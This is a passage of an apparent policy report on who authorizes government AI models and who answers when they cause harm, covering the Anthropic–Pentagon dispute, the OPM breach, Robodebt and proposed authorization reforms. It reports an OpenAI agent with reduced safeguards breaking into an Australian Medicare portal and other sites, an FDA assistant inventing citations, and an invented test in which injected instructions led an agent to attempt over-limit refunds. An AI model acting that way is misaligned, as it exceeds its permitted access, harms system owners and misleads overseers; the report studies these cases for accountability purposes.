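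On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that manipulation doesn't require a bad motive, and that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. He found that the department had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that the government could use this reading against any contractor that enforces restrictions it dislikes, even lawful ones.

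The section 4713 exclusion was still in force in November 2026. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

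### Who should set the limits?

The government argues that military decisions belong to people who answer to the public. After the D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the designation, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). The court was also concerned that suspending the designation would make the military keep dealing with an unwanted supplier of critical AI services during a major conflict (order reprinted on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

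Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits. If that is accurate, a commander might have to wait for a company's answer during an operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

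Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military makes military decisions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes him as saying that the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making." He defended the exception for lethal autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude couldn't yet carry it out reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He defended the exception for surveillance by arguing that AI makes things possible that existing law wasn't written to address. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

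How reliable a model is in combat is a question of fact. The developer knows a lot about how its model fails, and the department can test the model. A contractual ban is a crude way to use that knowledge, because it can remain after the weakness that justified it is fixed, and it no longer applies if the department buys a worse model from a less cautious company. Surveillance is a question of law and policy, on which a company has no special authority. The government has the better claim to decide it, since Congress can change the law and voters can remove officials, though that claim is weaker for secret programs. Anthropic was still entitled to decline the work. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, so the dispute was mostly about who gets to decide.

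An authorizing official needs to know where a limit is located, because the same prohibition works differently in a contract and in a model.

| Limit on use | Who sets it | What happens when a user requests a prohibited use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | The model may refuse |
| Real-time safeguards | Developer, sometimes adapted for a government customer | Commercial Claude may intervene; Claude Gov only records a score |
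| Usage policy | Developer and customer, by contract | Nothing, unless someone reports the breach |
| Condition in the authorization letter | Authorizing official | Depends on the agency's permissions and monitoring |

Testing a model can reveal refusals but not contractual limits. Judge Lin found that the department and cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operational use, and that Anthropic can't change a model once the department has deployed it. The government's remaining concern was that a new model might contain a hidden change reflecting the company's moral views. Testing reduces that risk, but testers could miss a refusal that then appears in the middle of an operation.

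At the May hearing, Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable," and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They considered this together with the government's distrust of the supplier. But the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. An official who worries about unpredictability therefore has the same reason to worry about the models that replace Claude.

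### The classified-network agreements

ExecutiveGov does not report the terms of the department's May 2026 agreements with eight companies. If the department followed its January order, the agreements contain the "any lawful use" provision. In February, Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns and would never hold a veto over the department.

The clause permitting every lawful use wouldn't rule out technical safeguards. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes an internal memorandum, later published by a news site, in which Amodei used the term "safety theater" for a "safety layer" that OpenAI had reportedly agreed on with the department in February. He was criticizing a competitor on the day the department turned against his own company, so his view isn't good evidence of how well the safeguard works. But the reported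 agreement suggests that a supplier can accept every lawful use in a contract and still build in technical restrictions. An official who authorizes one of these models would need to see both the contract and a description of any such safeguard.

### What the department asks of developers

In June 2026, Michael, who is also the department's chief technology officer, said that AI companies have a responsibility to be "careful and thoughtful" about the "weaponization potential" of their models, according to *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026). He was concerned about what he called cyber weapons, such as Anthropic's Mythos. Two days before he spoke, the White House had issued an executive order that set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse involving the industry.

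This fits the department's position on Anthropic if developers are supposed to stop criminals and foreign governments from exploiting a model without restricting lawful military uses. In practice, one safeguard can affect both lawful users and attackers, because a scientist and an attacker may make the same request. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into this problem in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to adjust the agency's access. The government later cited the episode in court as a reason to distrust Anthropic, but Judge Lin found no evidence that the CDC considered the limits malicious or even negligent.

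When a safeguard blocks a legitimate user, the usual remedy is to loosen it. Each time a developer does this for a government customer, the agency takes over some of the work of catching misuse. The official therefore can't count on the protections Michael described without checking which remain in the agency's version.

### What is left for the official

When a model is used under an "any lawful use" contract and its developer can't see the prompts, the authorization letter may be the only document that specifies what this system is for. An official can list the approved uses in the letter, require a new decision for any other use, and have someone outside the program review a sample of prompts. If those conditions are in place and the model's access is limited, an official can accept the risk of misuse by outsiders and employees much as officials do for other systems.

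The conditions offer less protection against the agency's own leaders. Hegseth's January order concerned suppliers' restrictions, but a program office might object just as strongly to an official's condition that blocks a lawful use. It could appeal to the official's superiors, and perhaps to the Barrier Removal Board. An official who gives way can still insist that the package include the test results, the developer's objections and the name of the leader who ordered the use. The official then accepts the risk that the system will do the task badly, and the file shows who decided to use it for that task.

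## Who is held responsible when an authorized model causes harm?

After a model causes harm, the official who authorized it may have to explain the decision to someone entitled to ask, such as a superior, an auditor or a committee of Congress. Superiors may also discipline the official, with anything from a reprimand to dismissal. If the official is legally liable, a court can order him or her to pay. NIST calls authorizing officials responsible and accountable for risk but does not specify penalties.

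An official can face one of these kinds of responsibility without the others. Suppose the official who authorized the claims agency's assistant can show that testers measured its error rate and that the authorization letter set a limit on it. That is a good answer, and it gives nobody a reason to discipline the official, but the widow whom the assistant misinformed about her survivor's payment has still lost money. If a court made the government compensate her, the judgment might not identify who made the mistake.

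### The routes for a US official

| Route | Who acts | Possible result for the official | Possible result for the person harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general or GAO review | Auditors | Critical findings | None directly |
| Congressional hearing | A committee | Public questioning, pressure to resign | Publicity, perhaps a new law |
| Personnel action | The official's superiors | Reprimand, suspension, demotion or removal | None |
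| Withdrawal of the authorization | The official or a superior | Loss of the system, perhaps of the power to sign | The harm stops |
| Lawsuit against the government | A court | Usually none | A corrected decision, sometimes money |

FISMA requires an independent evaluation of each agency's information security every year, usually by its inspector general. The evaluators can report that an authorization is missing or out of date, but they can't remove anyone. They are also likely to overlook a model's wrong answers, because an assistant with a current authorization passes the authorization check no matter how often it misleads people. Congressional committees tend to call agency heads and chief information officers to testify, so a lower-ranking official may never have to explain an authorization in public.

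Career employees are entitled to notice and a chance to reply before a serious penalty, and most can appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. The agency would have to show misconduct or poor performance, which would be difficult if the official had signed a complete package with no warning about the model. An agency also can't discipline someone who has retired.

Withdrawing the authorization is the quickest way to stop the harm. But the person best placed to withdraw it is usually the one who granted it, and doing so can look like admitting that the original decision was wrong.

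### Why a lawsuit rarely reaches the official

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States for harm that its employees cause through negligence. Since 1988, the government has replaced the employee as defendant if the employee was acting within the scope of the job. An official who carelessly authorizes a bad system will therefore almost never pay damages personally.

The government often won't pay either. The Act excludes claims based on a "discretionary function", even if the employee abused the discretion. The Supreme Court explained how to apply this exception in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a case about a baby who caught polio from an oral vaccine. The exception doesn't apply if a law, regulation or policy prescribed a specific course of action. If the employee had a choice, courts ask whether it was the sort that involves weighing public policy. The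 family claimed that the government had licensed the vaccine without receiving test data that its rules required, and the Court let the suit go ahead because officials had no discretion to skip that step.

Deciding whether a risk is acceptable is almost a textbook example of a protected choice, so a claimant would do better to show that the agency skipped a mandatory step. OMB's memorandum M-25-21 requires agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, so someone who lost a benefit because of an untested ranking model could argue that the agency had no choice about testing. No court appears to have decided whether the memorandum is specific enough for that argument to work. Vaguer rules strengthen the government's defense. DoD's refusal to set one standard of evidence for all AI models gives its teams useful flexibility, but it would also help government lawyers argue that the amount of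 testing was a matter of judgment.

The Federal Tort Claims Act also bars claims that arise from misrepresentation, and courts have applied this to careless statements as well as lies. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), a Social Security employee wrongly told Ann Hansen that she didn't qualify for a benefit, and she left without filing a written application. When she applied later, the Supreme Court refused to make the agency pay the benefits she had lost by applying late, even though its own manual told staff to encourage people to apply. A chatbot's wrong answer would probably have the same legal effect, but it could mislead everyone who asked the same question.

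The widow could still file a claim, appeal if the agency denied it and ask a court to order the payment. She could also seek damages under the Privacy Act of 1974 if the agency willfully kept inaccurate records about her and she unfairly lost a benefit as a result. The act might cover a false statement that a model wrote into her file, but not a wrong chat answer that never became part of a record.

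### What contracts leave with the vendor

The government's standard terms for buying commercial products have long included a warranty that the product suits the purpose described in the contract. They also free the seller from paying for consequential damages, the further losses that a defect causes, unless an express warranty provides otherwise. Under such terms, the claims agency might get a fault corrected or some fees back, but it would bear the cost of finding and repaying the claimants it had misled. Developers' own terms commonly make the customer responsible for checking a model's output. A large agency can negotiate better terms, but an official shouldn't assume that it has.

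Someone harmed by a model could sue the vendor, which might argue that it shares the government's legal protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected manufacturers of military equipment from some lawsuits if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer had warned of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. This defense fits a helicopter built to order better than a model sold to the general public. If courts extended it to AI, a system card could count as the warning, and responsibility for a weakness disclosed there might shift to the agency even if the authorizing official hadn't read about it.

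### The OPM breach

In the summer of 2015, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce and at the time handled background checks for security clearances, disclosed that hackers had stolen the records of more than 22 million people. Auditors had already warned about its system authorizations. Esser (2015), in *Statement of Michael R. Esser*, told Congress on behalf of the agency's inspector general that 11 of the 21 systems due for authorization in fiscal year 2014 were running without a valid one. OPM had 47 major systems in total.

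Some of the 11 systems were among OPM's most sensitive. Two were support systems that hosted over 65 percent of the systems the agency ran itself, and two more belonged to the office responsible for background investigations. The inspector general's own office co-owned another, which held no personal information. Esser thought a core cause was that system owners faced "no consequences" for missing an authorization. His office had recommended making compliance part of their performance standards. It had also asked the director to consider shutting the systems down, but OPM shut down none of them.

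OPM dealt with its lapsed authorizations partly by extending them. According to the audit for fiscal year 2015, as quoted by beSpacific, the chief information officer issued a memorandum in April 2015 extending every authorization that had expired or would expire by September 2016. The agency wanted to modernize its systems before reauthorizing them, but it soon abandoned that project. In its *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit*, the OPM Office of the Inspector General didn't treat the extensions as valid and counted up to 23 major systems without authorization.

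In a later audit quoted in FedScoop's *Audit*, the auditors acknowledged that a system without a valid authorization isn't necessarily insecure, although it is much more likely to contain undiscovered flaws. Esser didn't claim that the missing authorizations had let the hackers in.

The agency's director, Katherine Archuleta, resigned on July 10, 2015 (Hackett, *Federal personnel director submits surprise resignation after massive government data breaches*, 2015). Republican members of the House oversight committee repeatedly called for the removal of the chief information officer, Donna Seymour. She retired in February 2016, two days before she was due to testify (Roll Call, *OPM Officer Resigns Days Before Hearing on Massive Data Breach*, 2016). The committee's senior Democrat, Elijah Cummings, objected that experts inside and outside the agency had praised her competence and her response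 to the breach (House Oversight Committee Democrats, *Cummings Issues Statement on Retirement of OPM CIO Donna Seymour*, 2016).

*The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a report by the House Oversight Committee's Republican staff, concluded that OPM could have prevented the breach and that its leaders had ignored repeated advice from the inspector general. It listed the failure to keep authorizations current among the basic lapses and blamed "culture and leadership, not technology", as quoted in Biometric Update's *House oversight committee OPM breach report calls for zero trust model*. But no system owner or authorizing official appears to have lost a job over any of the 11 authorizations. The departures didn't fix the problem either. Nine months after Seymour left, Edwards (2016) reported in *Inspector General* that more than 18 systems still had no valid authorization.

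A federal employees' union sued Archuleta and Seymour personally, alleging negligence (Becker's Hospital Review's *OPM's CIO steps down after 8 months of data breach scrutiny*). The claims that survived were against OPM and its contractor KeyPoint. According to Justia's summary in *In re* (2019), the D.C. Circuit allowed a Privacy Act claim against OPM because the plaintiffs had alleged that the agency knowingly refused to put proper safeguards in place. The court did not let KeyPoint share the government's immunity because KeyPoint hadn't shown that the government directed the company's alleged security faults. The government and KeyPoint's successor settled in 2022 for $63 million, most of it from the government.

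The appeals court put a lot of weight on the auditors' warnings. According to Courthouse News, it found a willful failure in the allegation that OPM chose to keep operating "in the face of those repeated and forceful warnings". This gives officials an awkward incentive not to test an AI model, because a bad result in the file is a warning that a plaintiff could later use. But an official who acted on the result would have the best evidence of having taken care.

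### Robodebt

Australia went further in tracing responsibility to individuals than the United States did after the OPM breach. From July 2015 to November 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, its government demanded money from welfare recipients based on their averaged income. The scheme spread a person's annual earnings evenly across the year's two-week benefit periods, so someone who had worked for six months and honestly claimed benefits for the other six could seem to have been overpaid. Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, lost A$11,500 from her bank account without warning, according to Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing': robodebt victim's despair* (2026). The averaging was simple arithmetic, not AI, but it raises the same question of who is responsible when an approved system makes mistakes on a large scale.

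In July 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" (Gallagher, Rowland and Plibersek, *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*). In a sealed chapter, it referred individuals for further investigation, and two separate bodies then examined their conduct.

In September 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 of the 16 people it had investigated had broken the public service's code of conduct, 97 times in total. It named only two, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, who had each run the department responsible for the scheme. It found that Campbell had failed in 2017 to ensure her department sought legal advice, had not responded adequately to public criticism, and had restarted income averaging when she knew or ought to have known that the debts might be wrong. The commission did not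 substantiate an allegation that she had misled Cabinet. It found that Leon had told the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, that the legal position was not uncertain, and had been slow to act on advice that the scheme was unlawful.

The commission couldn't penalize the two women because they had left the public service. For five years, they must disclose the finding if asked when they apply for public service jobs. Some of those under investigation had argued that the law didn't allow an inquiry into former agency heads, and Parliament had to amend it in August 2024 so that the inquiry could finish. The commission recommended reprimands, fines and demotions for the four people still employed, one of whom retired before the penalty took effect.

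The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) declined to investigate the robodebt referrals in June 2024, partly because it couldn't compensate victims or punish anyone (The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*). It later did investigate, and in March 2026 it found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials in another department while they prepared the proposal for Cabinet in 2015, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017 (National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*). The NACC didn't refer either of them to prosecutors because their admissions couldn't be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

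Scott Morrison, later prime minister, was the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet. In its sealed chapter, the Royal Commission held that he had failed in his responsibility to ensure that Cabinet understood the proposal and that it was lawful. The NACC's deputy commissioner, Kylie Kilgour, disagreed. She did "not accept that Mr Morrison should have realised" that the proposal was misleading, according to a passage quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2026), a partisan outlet strongly critical of the result. She attributed his failure to notice to shortcomings in the departments that advised him (SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*).

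An authorizing official resembles Campbell in being a senior public servant with a duty of care, and Morrison in having to rely on specialists for technical advice. The public service commissioner, Gordon de Brouwer, wrote that "simply saying 'but I wasn't told' does not cut it", and that curiosity should be a public servant's default. An official who signed for a chatbot without asking how often it was wrong would fall short of that standard. Under Kilgour's standard, the official might be entitled to rely on the assessor, because Kilgour was judging honesty and good faith, while de Brouwer was judging diligence. Authorizing officials need de Brouwer's stricter standard, since nobody else in the process has the job of deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

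Australia disciplined or criticized people for concealing problems, ignoring complaints or not seeking advice. De Brouwer stressed that nobody breached the code by having the idea. The same standard would be reasonable for AI. An official who asks for evidence and sets sensible limits, but is unlucky, should have to explain the decision but not lose their job over it.

The investigations were slow, and the last NACC findings came more than six years after the scheme ended. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* criticized the NACC for hearing 39 witnesses in private, because the public couldn't judge their explanations. As in the OPM case, the government paid the victims. It repaid the unlawful debts, settled a class action and in 2025 agreed to pay another A$475 million.

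### An agent that no official had authorized

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government system, although no Australian official had agreed to its use. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that a minister released to Parliament in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics agency. Early on June 19, Australian time, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the national health insurance system. About three weeks later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

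The portal holds Medicare statistics, including spending data. According to OpenAI, the agent got the server to carry out its instructions without an account or password, read parts of internal program files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later said there was no evidence of access to personal information.

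OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, during a review of past training and testing that followed the Hugging Face attack. It told Australia on September 10, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address that Services Australia provides for tips from the public. Nobody noticed the email until a routine check of the inbox about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't learn what had happened until nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, but the Australian government added to it.

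OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6, after the company's head, Sam Altman, had declined to appear (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026)). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, and the company had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents.

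Kwon also suggested that Australian organizations should invest more in protecting their websites. He had a point, since he described the attack as "not super-sophisticated" and a criminal could presumably have used the same weakness. Australian agencies have their own authorization procedure, so someone in government had probably accepted the risk that an intruder might get into the portal. That person didn't choose to run an agent with reduced safeguards, couldn't stop it and didn't know it existed.

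OpenAI has answered for the incident through its apology and Kwon's testimony. It doesn't appear to have named the person who approved running the agent or announced any disciplinary action. Legal liability was unsettled in October, when the government was still considering whether the breach had violated Australian law. The government also set up a task force and was considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, a requirement OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome. By the end of November, the government was planning dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027.

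### Has any official been held to account for a model?

There appears to be no public case, in the United States or elsewhere, of an authorizing official being disciplined or held liable in court because a model they had authorized behaved badly. FDA staff said the Elsa assistant invented citations, but nobody seems to have been penalized for it. The OPM case concerned missing security paperwork, and the Robodebt case concerned an unlawful calculation.

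The closest foreign example is the Dutch government's resignation in January 2021. The tax authority had wrongly treated thousands of parents as childcare benefits fraudsters, partly with the help of a model that scored applications for risk. The ministers accepted political responsibility for years of harsh enforcement as well as for the model, and nobody had signed anything like a US risk acceptance for the model.

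Officials could have been disciplined for a model's errors without the public knowing, because agencies usually keep personnel actions confidential. Such cases are probably rare, though, because agencies have used language models widely for only a few years and DoD tells its officials that they aren't responsible for a model's performance. A superior who wanted to discipline an official for a model's errors would have to explain what rule the official had broken.

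### Many hands

Many officials contribute to a government decision in many ways, so it is hard to identify anyone who is morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). In the widow's case, a developer trained the model, engineers wrote its instructions, an assessor tested the controls, a program manager wanted it in service by spring, an official signed, and a clerk was too busy to review the conversation. Each of them can truthfully say that the others could have prevented the mistake.

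Thompson rejected two common ways of assigning responsibility. Blaming whoever is at the top is unfair if that person couldn't have known about or prevented the outcome. Blaming the organization as a whole treats the engineer who objected the same as the manager who ignored the objection. He preferred to ask whether each person's acts or omissions contributed to the harm, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. Ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who should have found out. The fact that somebody else would have done the same thing isn't an adequate excuse either, so an official can't escape responsibility by pointing out that the program would have found another signer.

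This approach suits authorizing officials because their excuses depend on facts that can be found in the file. An official who asked for an accuracy test and received a misleading one has a good excuse, while an official who never asked has a weak one. If the agency head ordered the use over the official's written objection, the official has a partial excuse and the agency head has more to explain.

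### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish was concerned about the opposite error, agreeing too quickly on whom to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organization behind it, despite having had little control over what the system did. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Investigators put much of the blame on the operators, although a misleading indicator light had suggested that an open valve was closed.

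When an AI office assistant causes harm, the person most likely to be blamed is the clerk who was supposed to check its output. An agency that disciplines the clerk for missing a rare error punishes the person with the least influence over the model. The authorizing official's signature can protect the clerk because it shows that someone more senior decided to rely on human review.

The official can become a crumple zone too. An official with 300 systems to oversee, a scan report to go on and a 30-day deadline for new models has less control than the title suggests. Congress could demand that person's resignation while the leaders who set the deadline and the company that supplied the model carry on as before. But Elish's argument applies less fully to the official than to an operator, because the official can attach conditions in advance or refuse authorization, while the operator has to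 respond to the machine within seconds.

Defenders of requiring a single official to sign can point to OPM, where program offices were responsible for getting authorizations but faced no consequences for failing to. A named signer gives the inspector general someone to question and gives the official a reason to read the authorization package. Without a named signer, an investigation may take years to establish who made the decision, as it did in Australia, and by then many of the people involved have left.

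That defense is partly right, but the OPM case shows what can go wrong when attention settles on one or two people. The committee got the departures it wanted, but the authorizations stayed out of date. Keeping one signer makes sense if investigators begin with that person's reasons and then follow the evidence to whoever withheld a test result, ordered the use or weakened a safeguard. The signature should record what the official knew and decided without shielding everyone else from questions.

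### Accepting risk for people who had no say

Even if an official answers fully for a decision afterwards, the widow never agreed to the risk that a model would misinform her. If officials needed the consent of everyone who bears a risk before accepting it, they could not accept the risk of any public system.

Government couldn't work if it needed the consent of every person affected by its decisions. Officials approve roads knowing that some people will die on them, and vaccines that protect millions seriously harm a few people. The argument for letting officials decide is that elected representatives gave them the authority, the public benefits overall, and the affected people can complain, vote and appeal.

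In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a stricter condition, that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A favorable total isn't enough, because it could combine large gains for some people with ruin for others. Suppose the claims assistant reduces serious errors from 15 a day to 10, but most of the remaining errors concern people with unusual family circumstances. Those families may be worse off than before, even though the total has improved. Under Hansson's condition, the official would need to look at whom the errors affect, and would have reason to send those families' questions to a clerk.

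Compensation matters for the same reason. If the agency quickly restored the widow's payment and covered her late rent, she would lose little from a system that helps most people. But because of the exceptions in the Federal Tort Claims Act, she will probably bear part of the loss. An official who accepts that risk for her is relying on a public benefit that she helps pay for and may not share. The official can reduce the unfairness by telling claimants that they are using a model, giving them a person to appeal to, and letting them keep their place in the queue and their right to back payments after a wrong answer, where the law allows it.

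The argument from elections doesn't work for people outside the country. Services Australia's users had no vote in the United States and no contract with OpenAI. NIST's wording on what an official accepts doesn't clearly cover a foreign government or its citizens. A US official who authorizes an agent with open internet access could still expose them to the same kind of intrusion. Those people can't vote the official's superiors out or count on a US court to compensate them, so the official has a stronger duty to block the agent's access to systems that nobody has agreed to let it use.

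## What would make the acceptance better informed?

An official can block an agent's access to other people's systems only if somebody has written down what the agent can reach. Several proposals, most of them from 2026, would give officials this kind of information or make it easier to act on. Each addresses some of the five conditions for a meaningful acceptance: authority over the risk, relevant information, understanding, freedom to refuse and accountability. No published trial shows that any of them improves real authorization decisions.

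### Approvals that rise with an agent's authority

Gleb Tsipursky, a consultant on AI adoption, proposed an "authority ladder" in FedScoop in September 2026, with specific controls at each level. Agencies could deploy advisory systems widely with ordinary privacy, accuracy and review controls. Agents that take reversible actions would work in a confined environment with short-lived credentials and a log of every action. An agency would need an independent evaluation, strong isolation, continuous monitoring and a tested incident plan before letting an agent run code on live systems, write to outsiders without review or alter important records.

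Every agent would also come with an "authority statement" listing its credentials, network reach, data access and the actions it can take without human approval. This would better inform the official, because someone who can't judge a model's training can still judge whether the agent should hold a purchasing account. The statement should take little extra work, since engineers must set these permissions anyway. But Tsipursky has contracting officers and chief information officers approve each increase, and doesn't mention authorizing officials. An agency that adopted the ladder would have to make sure that whoever accepts the risk also approves each increase.

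Agents would need their own accounts for the statement to mean much. If an agent works through an employee's account, the log may not show which of them acted, according to FedScoop's commentary *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*. The commentary also recommends limiting an agent's authority to the task, resource and time it needs.

The main weakness of the ladder is its lowest level, because advice can do harm. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a proposed method for deciding how to deploy AI agents, points out that recommendations can have serious effects even if the system takes no action itself. The claims agency's ranking model never changes a record, but its rankings determine who waits. An agency should therefore place a system according to what people do with its output as well as what it can do itself. OMB's high-impact category already depends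 on the effect of the output, but agencies interpret the category themselves. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management told agencies that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category that needs more scrutiny, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

The lowest level also depends on people having time to review the advice. In October, Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that an Agriculture Department IT official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts. At a conference that week, Rudolf Rojas of the Agriculture Department doubted that agencies could involve a person at every step, while Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection insisted that they must (MeriTalk, *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*, 2026). If nobody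 checks an advisory tool's output, the tool has in effect moved up a level, so the authority statement should also include who reviews the output and how many hours they have for it.

### A second signature for behavior

Another official could sign for the model's behavior while the authorizing official signs for the system's security. Civilian agencies already need a separate signature for high-impact AI. Extending that requirement to defense systems and office tools would make someone decide whether ordinary mistakes are tolerable.

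If a system could cause severe or irreversible harm, Srivastava's R-BED method requires the person who approves it to be someone other than the people who evaluated it and those who run the business it serves. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, argue that adding signatures may not be enough, because one person can have the final decision over several approval steps. In their theory, a safety authority is independent only if nobody can normally waive the need for its acceptance. The theory concerns software organizations in general, and they haven't tested it.

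By that standard, two signers in one agency are not fully independent, because both answer to the agency head. A realistic compromise would let the head overrule either signer, but only by giving written reasons.

A good second signer for the logistics command would be the head of the office that interprets supply regulations, who can recognize a wrong answer and gains little from a quick launch. This signature would improve understanding and make someone responsible for the errors that DoD's guide leaves without an owner. It would also take another senior person's time and add another queue. Each signer might assume that the other had checked the difficult parts, which would worsen the problem of many hands. The letter should therefore assign each risk to a named signer, and both should see all the evidence.

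### Authorizations that expire with their evidence

NIST lets officials attach conditions and an end date to an approval. Srivastava would make these compulsory. An authorization would name the person who granted it, its end date and the events that cancel it, and it couldn't outlast the evidence it depends on. An official could deploy a system, stop it or choose "Restrict", which allows limited use while evidence is incomplete. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) similarly proposes a digital certificate that an authority could grant with conditions and later suspend or revoke.

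Srivastava illustrates R-BED with an invented customer service agent that can issue refunds. Testers hide instructions in notes that the agent reads, and in 3 of 20 attempts the agent tries to pay a refund above its limit. Separately, the testers force 25 over-limit requests to see whether the payment system blocks them. It blocks all 25, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 13.7 percent (his formula is slightly stricter than the rule of three). The maximum acceptable rate, set beforehand, was 10 percent, so the test doesn't show whether the system meets it. Engineers then add an independent check outside the model, and a reviewer from outside the team forces 60 more attempts. None gets through, which lowers the upper bound on the failure rate to 6 percent.

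Even then, the official would approve only a 30-day pilot on 5 percent of customer requests, because nobody has evidence from realistic use. Under Srivastava's rules, the 5 percent limit wouldn't be enough by itself, because it reduces how many people a failure could reach without preventing the harmful payment. The official would also need a tested control that blocks that payment.

Cuneo and colleagues propose an "operating envelope", which specifies permitted and prohibited actions, spending and resource limits, and when the agent must ask for help. Staff may narrow the envelope immediately if something goes wrong, but widening it takes a new decision. Another office may reuse the tests, but not the authorization. This rule is stricter than the automatic reciprocity Carroll recommends for the military, and it suits model behavior better.

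Short authorizations strengthen the official's authority and freedom to refuse, since letting an approval lapse is easier than withdrawing it. They also keep the evidence current. But an official with 300 systems and 90-day authorizations would face about 1,200 decisions a year, or 23 a week. Nobody could consider that many carefully, and the agency might extend them all with a single memorandum, as OPM did in 2015. If only the 30 riskiest systems had 90-day authorizations and the rest had three-year ones, the official would make about four decisions a week. Srivastava's defaults also vary with risk, from 90 days for the most serious risks to a year for minor ones, though he describes them as illustrative.

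### Independent tests and automated attackers

Requiring an accuracy test in the authorization package would improve the official's information more directly than any other proposal. Tsipursky wants independent evaluation only for the most powerful agents. Srivastava defines four levels of independence, from testing by the team that built the system to testing by an outside party with no commercial interest in the result. When the possible harm is severe, he doesn't allow the official to rely on the builders' tests alone.

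Meeting the requirement mostly takes expert time. Marking 600 answers at three minutes each takes 30 hours, and someone also has to write the questions. The requirement could still achieve less than hoped, because an independent evaluator can run a poor test, and misalignment is hard for any outsider to measure. A rule that required only "an independent evaluation" would probably produce a general report on a popular model. The rule should require a test of the finished system, in the version staff will use, on questions from their work.

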